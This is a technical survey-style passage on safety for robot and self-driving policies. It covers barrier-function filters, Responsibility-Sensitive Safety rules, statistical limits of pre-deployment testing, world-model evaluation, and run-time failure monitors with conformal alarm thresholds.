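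where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. Far from the limit, the margin may shrink quickly. Near the limit it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

For a car at speed $v$, a distance $D$ from an obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by $b$, a suitable margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h = D - v^2/2b$. If the car accelerates at $a$, then $\dot h = -v - va/b$, and the condition becomes

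$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $v$ = 10 m/s, $b$ = 5 m/s² and $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, the filter allows the following.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter allows this at 40 metres, holds the speed constant at 30 metres and brakes at 20 metres. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter act later and brake harder.

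Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, attach a filter of this kind, AEGIS, to the output of a flow-matching robot policy. A vision-language model names the object most likely to get in the way, and depth cameras measure its shape. Software encloses the object and the robot's gripper in two ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as the margin. It then finds the permitted command $u$ closest to the policy's own:

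$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Other developers apply the limit while the policy is still generating the action. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes SafeDiffuser, which restricts the denoising steps so that the finished sample belongs to a safe set. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) combines barrier functions with flow-matching planners, and *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds barrier functions into the action generation of a vision-language-action model. After an early correction, the remaining steps can adjust the rest of the movement to fit it. These corrections also add computation to policies that already have trouble generating actions fast enough to control the motors.

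### When the correction causes the failure

Hu and colleagues report that the AEGIS filter improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. When *SafeDojo* tested the filter on the same benchmark with a different policy, task success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%, and collision-free success fell from 39.0% to 28.5%. A larger share of the completed attempts was free of collisions, but the robot failed many tasks it would have completed without the filter.

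Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. When a barrier filter steers the robot away from danger, the robot often ends up in positions that no demonstration contains, and a diffusion policy may be unable to continue from there. In one of their tasks, a robot arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. With a barrier filter, the arm succeeded in 43% of trials, and plots of its path show it leaving the region of the demonstrations and failing to recover.

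Their alternative, PACS, changes the robot's speed but not its path. Software turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory. A thousand times a second, it calculates every place a nearby person could reach, given a maximum speed and a measurement error. The robot continues if it could advance a little further and still stop before any possible contact. Otherwise it brakes along the same path. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the robot doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

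Success on the sorting task was 80% with PACS and 77% without it, but the unfiltered policy broke the safety limits in every trial. For tasks that involve touch, such as taking a block from someone's hand, PACS limits the energy of an impact instead of forbidding contact. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away and 0.014 joules for one that could get trapped. Römer and colleagues recorded no violations in 120 filtered trials across three tasks and two kinds of policy. The feeding trials used a printed face, apart from a demonstration with a real person.

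If a box blocks the path and nobody moves it, a robot that brakes along the path stops in front of the box and waits. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such objects to future work. Stopping is also a poor emergency response for a car on a motorway.

An on/off filter, which either allows an action or overrides it, can block useful work. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot has to lift an open bag. The unfiltered policy spills the contents, while an on/off filter prevents the spill but also stops the lift. The paper attributes part of the problem to margins learned from safe/unsafe labels, which change abruptly at the boundary and so give no warning until the last moment. A margin that changes smoothly allows small corrections earlier.

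Developers can also train the policy with the filter running. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts the filter's interventions and uses a constrained method to keep the number low. The policy practises in the states that the filter creates and learns to avoid needing it.

### What a guarantee depends on

The proof behind a filter applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and the real robot can differ from that model. In the braking example, suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead. With the assumed braking limit of 5 m/s², the car stops with 2 metres to spare. If rain reduces the real limit to 3 m/s², the car needs almost 17 metres to stop and hits the child at about 5 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed.

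Perception can fail in the same way. The AEGIS guarantee assumes the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. But the vision-language model names only one obstacle, and the proof covers the gripper but not the robot's elbow. The software also discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre to remove noise, and these could include the handle of a pan.

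A filter also works only if someone has written the right limit. If the child steps out 8 metres ahead, the margin is negative from the first moment and no filter can help. A useful limit would have slowed the car earlier by treating the front edge of the van as a place where a person might appear. In the 2023 study of interventions, the filter prevented every violation in one simulated task, but in another the robot still broke a rule about which buttons to press because the filter did not cover buttons.

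Writing limits in ordinary language could make it easier to add missing ones. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a safety value function that takes the limit as text, so one filter can serve different homes and users. The filter reduced violations in pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, but transferred only partly to limits it was not trained on, even those from the same families. If the network misinterprets part of a written limit, that limit gives weaker protection than an equation would, and the user may not notice.

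### Written rules for driving

Engineers have tried to write down safety limits for driving as a whole. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel's Mobileye division proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper argues that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it. RSS instead bases its rules on the worst behaviour that is reasonable to expect from other drivers.

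The first rule is not to hit someone from behind. If the car behind travels at $v_r$ and the car in front at $v_f$, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

In the formula, the front car brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ for a response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 second, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 56.5 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 61.5 metres, so a car that follows the rule and stays 56.5 metres behind is too close.

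Such rules suit generative planners because software can check a finished plan against them without knowing how the planner produced it. If the plan breaks a rule, the software can make the vehicle brake instead. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim of RSS as a mathematical proof that following the rules prevents collisions. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the proofs to intersections. It explains that RSS splits the safety claim in two and proves only the conditional part, which is that no collision follows if the stated conditions hold.

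Critics say those conditions leave out too much. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the promise as zero accidents if all cars in traffic follow the rules, a condition most roads today don't meet. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that RSS assumes a system that never malfunctions and detects every road user perfectly. The paper still uses RSS for driving decisions but adds separate monitoring for faults.

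Even with perfect sensors, the rules protect only against hazards that someone has specified. Suppose a ladder falls from the lorry in front and stops almost where it lands. The 56.5-metre distance is based on the lorry needing 25 metres to stop, but the ladder needs almost none, so the car behind may hit it. A rule for fallen loads would raise the distance to about 82 metres. Engineers can't add such a rule for every conceivable hazard because, as the 2017 paper argues, a driver who allowed for the extreme worst case could not drive at all.

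## Testing before deployment

Suppose a developer has trained a new policy for the drawer arm and must decide whether to release it. The policy opens the drawer in 95% of attempts, but in one attempt out of 200 it pulls so hard that the cutlery flies out. The developer doesn't know either rate. Every available test gives some information about how often the policy opens the drawer, but most give very little about how often it pulls too hard.

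### Estimating success from old recordings

The cheapest test doesn't move the robot at all. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from recordings of people and other policies. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, adapted one form of it, fitted Q-evaluation, to robots with cameras. Software trains a new critic on the recordings with the target

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\bar Q(s_{t+1},a')\right] & \text{before the last step},\\ \hat r & \text{at the last step,}\end{cases}$$

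where $\hat r$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The candidate policy $\pi$ supplies the next action $a'$ but stays fixed, so it can't drift towards actions that this critic overrates. Averaging the critic's estimates over the recorded starting positions gives the policy's expected return, which equals its success rate when $\gamma = 1$.

Deng and colleagues tried this on a real arm that stacked blocks. None of the recordings came from the three policies they tested, whose true success rates ranged from 33% to 81%. The estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true rate, compared with 10.3% to 24.5% for three learned world models, a kind of simulator discussed below. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that the method was more accurate than the best world model.

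The method's accuracy depends on what the recordings contain. In a simulated chain of five tasks, it estimated that the policy would finish all five in 54% of attempts, but the true figure was 76%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to having few recordings of the later tasks. For the drawer arm, if no recording contains a pull above 25 newtons, the method can only extrapolate the value of a harder one. The labels may also fail to distinguish a violent pull from a gentle one. Deng and colleagues took theirs from a vision-language model that is given only the end of the attempt, when a drawer looks much the same after either kind of pull.

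### Keeping the training critic out of the test

A high score from the critic used in training is not independent evidence that the policy is good, although reusing that critic would save work because it already gives a value for every action. The score may reflect the critic's errors rather than a real gain, as Shi and colleagues pointed out about their AirPods scores.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared critics' estimates with actual returns on a simulated running robot. They ran each policy three times from each of 1,000 recorded situations and actions. The training critic's estimates were biased upwards. Critics trained from scratch on separate recordings did not have this bias, although their errors still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement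 Learning* (2020) also found that training critics overestimated their policies on every task, and that fitted Q-evaluation greatly reduced the overestimation.

The same caution applies to reward models. If Robometer is used both to train a policy and to score its test runs, it can count opening the wrong drawer as a success both times. The check that Luo and colleagues recommend running before training avoids this problem because its outcome labels come from a simulator or a person. A new critic trained on the same recordings is only a partial remedy because it has the same gaps.

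### Recorded scenes and simulators

Open-loop testing gives the policy recorded observations and scores its output against the recorded action or with a formula such as PDMS. This is fast enough for thousands of scenes, but the policy's actions never change what it observes next. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and each new plan turns it one degree too far left. In the test, that error moves the car 9 centimetres in half a second, and the next recorded scene starts from the correct position. On the road, if the planner repeats the error every half-second without correcting it, the car is about 3 metres off course after four seconds.

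NAVSIM's second version partly addresses this. Its hard test has 244 real scenes and 4,164 artificial ones rendered from 3D reconstructions (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SIMSCALE*). Tian and colleagues created training scenes with the same rendering technique, which raised planners' scores on this test by up to 8.6 points. Familiarity with rendered images may explain part of the gain, but scores also rose by up to 2.9 points on a test with only real scenes. They selected the training examples using the test's scoring rules, so a fault that those rules don't penalize could persist through both training and testing.

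In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what it observes next. The developer supplies the policy and a model of the robot and its surroundings, then measures success rates, collisions and exact contact forces over as many runs as the computers can handle. The results are only as accurate as that model. If the real drawer sticks and the simulated one slides freely, the violent pull may never occur in simulation. In driving, Zhu and colleagues found that changing only how the car followed its plans could turn a gain into a loss.

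Simulation gives a useful but imperfect ranking of robot policies. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared the ranking of five policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that copies real robot set-ups, with their ranking on real robots. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.60, which means that, if there were no ties, the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly.

### Learned world models as simulators

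A world model learns from video to predict what the cameras will show after each action. It can replace a hand-built simulator. The policy chooses each action from the predicted images, the world model predicts the next images, and a vision-language model evaluates the finished video.

The best published rankings closely match those from real robots. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight policies this way, starting each run from a real RoboArena image and generating 4,186 videos. RoboArena is a benchmark in which, according to Kadam and Parsa, evaluators at seven institutions compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which. The *RoboWorld* results had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy, with 120 real and 120 generated runs for each.

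Not all world models do this well. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations with a conventional simulator of between 0.48 and 0.99 for six of them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested, because a new policy may visit unfamiliar states or exploit an error in the model.

A world model's predicted success rates can correlate perfectly with the real ones and still be wrong. If three policies truly succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time and a world model predicts 97%, 98% and 99%, the correlation is 1. The developer would expect the best policy to fail once in 100 attempts, when it actually fails once in 10. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model should also preserve a policy's risk profile, but its main measure is a correlation between success rates.

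World models learn mostly from successful recordings, so they often make policies look too good. In one *MiraBench* (2026) case, the real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed a clean lift. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. Additional training can reduce such errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in success rates to 7.1 points, from 12.9 for a baseline that tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps.

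World models can also underestimate how well a policy performs. One that *PrimeSim* (2026) used for comparison rated the three best of eight policies 12 to 18 points too low. In the five-task chain that Deng and colleagues tested, the policy completed the whole chain 76% of the time, but all three world models estimated 0%. Each predicted image builds on earlier predictions, so mistakes accumulate over a long task.

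How a policy fails matters as much for safety as how often it fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. They counted planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The frequencies of these failures in the world models differed from those in the simulator by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. They also changed scenes just enough to lower the policy's success rate. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the world model understated the drop, so a developer relying on it would think the policy safe over a wider range of conditions than it is.

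A policy trained inside a world model needs a different test. *WoVR* (2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the predicted video but fails on the real robot, and warns that training moves the policy into situations the model predicts poorly. A video also contains no direct measurement of force, so it may not reveal a fault like the drawer arm's.

### Supervised trials on real robots

Trials on hardware include real friction, cameras and delays. Their main weakness is that they are slow, so most researchers run few of them. For example, *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) checked its world model against five real runs for each task and policy.

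The Toyota Research Institute ran a much more careful set of trials to examine whether diffusion policies benefit from training on many tasks before they specialise in one (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, *Science Robotics*, 2026). The researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. They tested each policy 50 times on real robots or about 200 times in simulation for each task and condition.

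The people running the real trials didn't know which policy controlled the robot. For each starting arrangement, they tested every policy in random order so that changes in lighting during the day would not favour one of them. Before each run, they positioned the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. Afterwards, they answered yes-or-no questions about progress and mistakes, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple.

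Testing this carefully revealed differences that smaller studies would miss. Across 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, the specialised multitask policies clearly beat single-task policies on three under normal conditions and on ten under changed conditions. Barreiros and colleagues note that 50 runs usually leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they think many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

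The study also shows that an average can hide frequent failures on a single task. In simulated tests of turning a cup upside down, a multitask policy left the robot motionless in 89 of 200 runs. After all the trials, the team discovered that it had scaled some training data incorrectly, and the data released in April 2026 include simulated tests with the error corrected. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* also reports that a second group of reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the recorded result in 2.3% of cases. That error rate is small for comparing policies, but it is more than four times the rate of the drawer arm's dangerous pull.

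The researchers made the tasks hard enough for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. The trials were not meant to establish that any policy is safe. The policies learned by imitation, so the study doesn't cover faults that come from a critic.

### How much a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

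$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a policy completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. Shi and colleagues gave each method 25 attempts in their main AirPods comparison, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a failure rate of one in nine. Römer and colleagues recorded no safety violations in 120 filtered trials, which is compatible with a violation rate of 2.5%. For the drawer arm, 50 runs have a 78% chance of missing the violent pull, and 300 runs still have a 22% chance.

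These figures assume that the runs are independent samples of the conditions in which people will use the robot. Suppose the developer makes ten runs in each of five kitchens and sees no failure. If the violent pull depends on the type of drawer, the extra runs in each kitchen add little, so the test amounts to five samples. Up to 45% of kitchens could then have a drawer that triggers the fault.

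Choosing the version with the highest test score adds another error, because that score is likely to be too high. If ten versions of a policy all succeed 80% of the time and each gets 50 runs, the highest score will average about 88%. The developer can correct this by testing the chosen version again in new runs and reporting only those results.

### Road trials with a safety operator

A car can go through the same kinds of tests and then drive on public roads with a trained operator ready to take over. The developer records the distance driven, near misses and interventions. But if the operator brakes when a child steps out from in front of a van, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. The developer can replay the moment in simulation without the intervention, although the simulator's errors can then affect the result. The number of interventions also depends on the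 operator, because cautious operators take over more often.

Road deaths are too rare for test driving to establish a self-driving fleet's death rate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule above, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (440 million km) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A software update that changes how the car drives would make all the earlier miles weaker evidence.

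Developers now replay rare situations in simulation, stage some of them on closed tracks, and continue to compare crash rates with those of human drivers after release. They also count events that are more frequent than deaths, such as injuries. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a planner could avoid most minor collisions and still pass parked vans too fast.

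### Changing the scene and the instruction

Ordinary benchmarks usually test a policy in scenes much like those it trained on. A stress test changes one or more features of the scene to find out what the policy depends on. Kadam and Parsa describe LIBERO-Plus, which makes seven kinds of change to a standard simulated benchmark. Moving the camera or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. In LIBERO-PRO, the success rates of two well-known models fell to zero when the objects were moved slightly. The newer π0.5 did better but reached only 38% on one group of tasks.

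Many of the models tested in LIBERO-Plus largely ignored the instruction. A policy that ignores the words will succeed just as often when the tester says "pull out the drawer" instead of "open the drawer", and testers could easily mistake this for robustness. They also need to ask for something else in the same scene, as Holk and colleagues did by asking for a different object.

In *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test policies in conditions that differ from those in training. They recorded their simulated training data at tidy tables with steady lighting, then added tests with clutter, random lighting, new textures and different table heights. On real robots, they changed the colour and texture of the tabletop and scattered other objects on it. Making all such changes at once shows whether a policy still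 works, but not which change makes it fail. To identify the cause, testers need to vary one feature at a time and then try combinations.

### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most of its runs on easy scenes. Testers can instead choose scenes that are likely to cause trouble, or have software alter a scene repeatedly until the policy fails. *StressDream* (2026) applies a similar method to world models for robots and cars. The tester describes a failure in words, and software steers the predicted video towards it. If a planned movement causes no failure even in these pessimistic predictions, that is some evidence that it is safe. If it leads to a collision, the tester still has to check that the collision could really happen, because the software steered the prediction towards a failure.

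A search of this kind finds failures faster, but the share of failed runs no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary use. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each scene occurs in ordinary use, $p(x)$, and how often they chose it, $q(x)$. They give each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ failed}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

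Suppose a child steps out in one of every 2,000 real passes of the parked van. A tester simulates 1,000 passes, making a child step out in half of them, and the car hits the child in 50. The raw failure rate is 5%. Each failure has a weight of (1/2,000)/(1/2) = 1/1,000, so the corrected estimate is one collision in 20,000 passes. Random testing would have needed about 20,000 simulated passes, on average, to produce one collision.

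The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of $p(x)$. If the tester believed that a child steps out once in 10,000 passes, the same runs would give an estimate of one collision in 100,000 passes. When software alters scenes step by step until the policy fails, $q(x)$ is often unknown, and the result shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that they are rare, since the software may not have tried the scenes that cause them.

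### What a test report should contain

Before the final runs begin, the developer should decide which harms to count and what rate is acceptable. Otherwise, the developer can easily explain away a failure, such as a single run in which cutlery fell on the floor. A report on the drawer arm could contain the following entries, shown here with invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact system tested | Policy weights, sampling settings, motor controller and force limit, as in the planned release |
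| Intended use | Kitchen drawers with wooden fronts, adults present |
| Harm, separate from success | No pull above 25 newtons in 600 runs, by force sensor |
| Upper bounds | At most 0.5% of attempts in the 12 kitchens tested; up to 22% of other kitchens could have a drawer that triggers the fault |
| Independence | New runs, labelled by people; no scores from the training critic or reward model |
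| Selection | Best of nine versions, chosen in earlier runs that the report excludes |
| Changed conditions | Separate results for lighting, camera position, clutter, wording and a different target drawer |
| Failures found by search | Two, with instructions for reproducing them; rate unknown |
| Interventions | Every takeover, with its reason and a replay in simulation |
| Not tested | Children in the room, wet handles, drawers with glass |

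The developer should also attach the result of every run, including aborted ones, so that a reviewer can recalculate the rates and look for patterns that don't show up in an average. The report can then serve as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the developer later raises the number of candidate actions or replaces the motor controller, the results of the 600 runs no longer apply to the changed robot, and the developer has to repeat the force tests.

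## Detecting failure during operation and handing over control

Testing never finds every fault, so some failures will first appear in use. A run-time monitor is software that checks a policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Unlike a safety filter, which enforces a specified limit, a monitor estimates whether the policy's attempt at a task is going wrong, whatever the reason.

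The software computes a score from the policy's proposed actions, its internal features, the camera images or a critic's estimates, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is too high, the robot slows down, stops, tries again or calls a person. For the drawer arm, the score might rise as the gripper starts to slip off the handle, and the robot might then let go and back away. Even an accurate score is of little use if the alarm comes too late to keep the cutlery from spilling.

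### Disagreement between successive plans

A policy that produces action chunks usually replans before it finishes a chunk, so successive plans overlap in time. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this overlap in an early monitor called STAC. Each time the policy replans, STAC samples a batch of plans and compares it with the previous batch. The score is the sum of the differences so far:

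$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\left(\bar\pi_i,\; \tilde\pi_{i+1}\right).$$

Here $j$ is the number of times the policy has replanned, $\bar\pi_i$ is the range of actions in one batch for the overlapping moments, and $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ is the range in the next batch for the same moments. $\hat D$ measures how far apart the two ranges are. Comparing single plans would cause false alarms, because behind the parked van one sampled plan may be to pull out and the next to wait even though the policy hasn't changed. Two large batches would contain a similar mix of these plans.

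In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and the policy succeeded 41% of the time. STAC raised an alarm in 99% of the failed runs and 7% of the successful ones. Monitors that measured only how unfamiliar the images looked raised an alarm in every successful run, so an unfamiliar scene is a poor sign of failure when the policy can handle it.

STAC works less well when a policy is consistently wrong. In tests dominated by such failures, it detected only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that checks from video whether the task is progressing. Together they detected 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combination detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

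Training with a value function could make consistent failures more common. If a critic overrates squeezing past the van, the policy may plan the same fast pass every time, and STAC would detect no disagreement between the plans.

### Internal features and predicted consequences

Other monitors learn to detect failure from labelled runs. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs from several tasks, then tests it on tasks it has not seen. The network takes as input the internal features that a vision-language-action model computes just before it produces an action. Its average AUROC for separating failed from successful runs was 0.78 across four simulated settings, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The check takes less than a millisecond because the model has already computed the features.

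SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot worked normally for the first half. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) had people mark when each failure began, for 15% of the runs on the training tasks. With the π0 policy, AUROC on new tasks rose from 0.68 to 0.82. With OpenVLA, both methods stayed close to chance. In its developers' own tests, SAFE reached 0.73 with OpenVLA after training on seven tasks rather than three, so the variety of the training tasks may matter a great deal.

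*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a policy's internal features can signal failure before it is visible in the scene, but that developers must refit a monitor built on these features for each policy. Ma and colleagues found that policies fail in different ways. π0 often repeated an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST tended to swing its arm about, and OpenVLA frequently stopped moving.

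*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) detects failures with two separate networks, without using the policy's internal features. One network scores the current camera images. The other takes those images and the proposed actions, predicts how the scene will change, and scores the prediction. Either score can trigger an alarm. The second network can trigger one for a hard pull on a drawer while the drawer still looks normal, provided its training runs included pulls that ended badly. When the researchers retrained this network without the actions, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that cause no alarm, so guessing scores 50%.

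On real robots, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. On unseen simulated tasks, it was 68%. The real robots kept running after each alarm so that the researchers could compare monitors on the same runs. The experiment therefore measured detection but didn't test whether stopping the robots would have prevented harm.

Training data from real failures is also scarce. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that its detector perfectly separated successes from failures on one simulated benchmark. On a physical robot, with at most 14 failures per task to learn from, its AUROC was 0.84 (margin of error 0.64 to 1.00), with 13% false alarms.

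### Setting the alarm threshold

A low threshold stops the robot too often, and a high one misses failures. Most of these monitors set the threshold by conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. Suppose a developer has $n = 99$ such runs, notes the highest score in each, and accepts false alarms in $\alpha = 5\%$ of successful runs. The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

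$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95.$$

If a new successful run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions below, between and above the 99 sorted scores. Five of those positions are above the 95th smallest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

That figure is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. For any particular set of 99, the true rate will usually lie between about 2% and 10%. Smaller sets give weaker guarantees. Agia and colleagues had ten calibration runs for the chair task, so even setting the alarm threshold at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11.

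Conformal prediction gives no bound on missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet a 5% limit on false alarms in successful runs but miss 95% of failures. Agia and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that guaranteeing detection would also require data from failed runs.

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts fail, and the monitor detects 80% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. An operator who finds nothing wrong after about three out of four alarms may start to dismiss them without looking.

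The false-alarm guarantee also lapses when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real robot with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. With π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Adding varied scenes and instructions to the training and calibration runs raised SAFE's score to 0.54, still below that baseline. With π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

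*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that better policies left fewer undetected failures in total, but that the failure monitor missed a larger share of the failures that still occurred. For example, if training cuts failures from 30 to 10 per 100 attempts and undetected failures from 6 to 4, the share missed doubles from 20% to 40%. A developer who updates the policy therefore needs to test the monitor again, even if the monitor's code is unchanged.

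### Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor can easily raise early alarms if accuracy doesn't matter. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a monitor called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm on average 16% of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. One version of SAFE reached 80% balanced accuracy, but its average alarm came 93% of the way through, counting each missed failure as 100%. Another version, trained with labels that rose gradually during failed runs, raised its alarm at 64% on average, but its balanced accuracy fell to 69%.

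These percentages do not show how much warning a person would get, because the failure may start at any point in the run. Ma and colleagues compared alarms with the marked start of each failure. At FailureSpot's most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, but some individual alarms could still have come too late. An alarm before the marked start can also be a false alarm that happens to precede a failure. In the study of sparse features, a simpler monitor raised alarms sooner on two simulated benchmarks, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the failure had begun.

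The robot may also keep moving while the policy computes its next actions. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 7.5 cm during 150 milliseconds of inference, and another 50 cm while it executes a one-second chunk of actions without a new camera image. If a hand enters the workspace just after the camera captures an image, the arm can therefore move 57.5 cm before the policy receives the next one.

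A separate monitor can interrupt the chunk only if it is fast enough. The table shows how far the same arm would travel during one check. Liu and colleagues measured the check times in every row but the last, which comes from Agia and colleagues.

| Monitor | Time per check | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP, current images only | 10 ms | 0.5 cm |
| SAFE, including the policy's own inference | 67 ms | 3.4 cm |
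| ReAP, predicted consequences, including the policy's inference | 81 ms | 4.1 cm |
| STAC | 224 ms | 11 cm |
| Diff-DAgger | 776 ms | 39 cm |
| GPT-4o, judging video over the internet | 14 s | 7 m |

The robot can wait for each check to finish before it moves, but this slows the task. Agia and colleagues use the slow video check only for non-urgent failures, such as a stalled robot. The arm also needs time to brake after any alarm.

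### When the critic is also the monitor

A critic can serve as a convenient monitor because it already predicts how an attempt will turn out, but if it helped train the policy, it can miss failures that its own mistakes caused. For example, if the drawer-opening arm learns to pull too hard because its critic overrates force, the critic's estimate will rise when the arm does so, and a monitor that triggers when the estimate falls will miss the failure.

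Suppose there are 20 kinds of harmful movement, each occurring once in 1,000 attempts, and the critic overrates one of them. Before training, a monitor based on this critic misses 5% of harmful movements. Training then makes each of the 19 correctly rated kinds 100 times rarer and the overrated kind ten times more common. With the same critic, the monitor now misses 98% of the remaining harmful movements.

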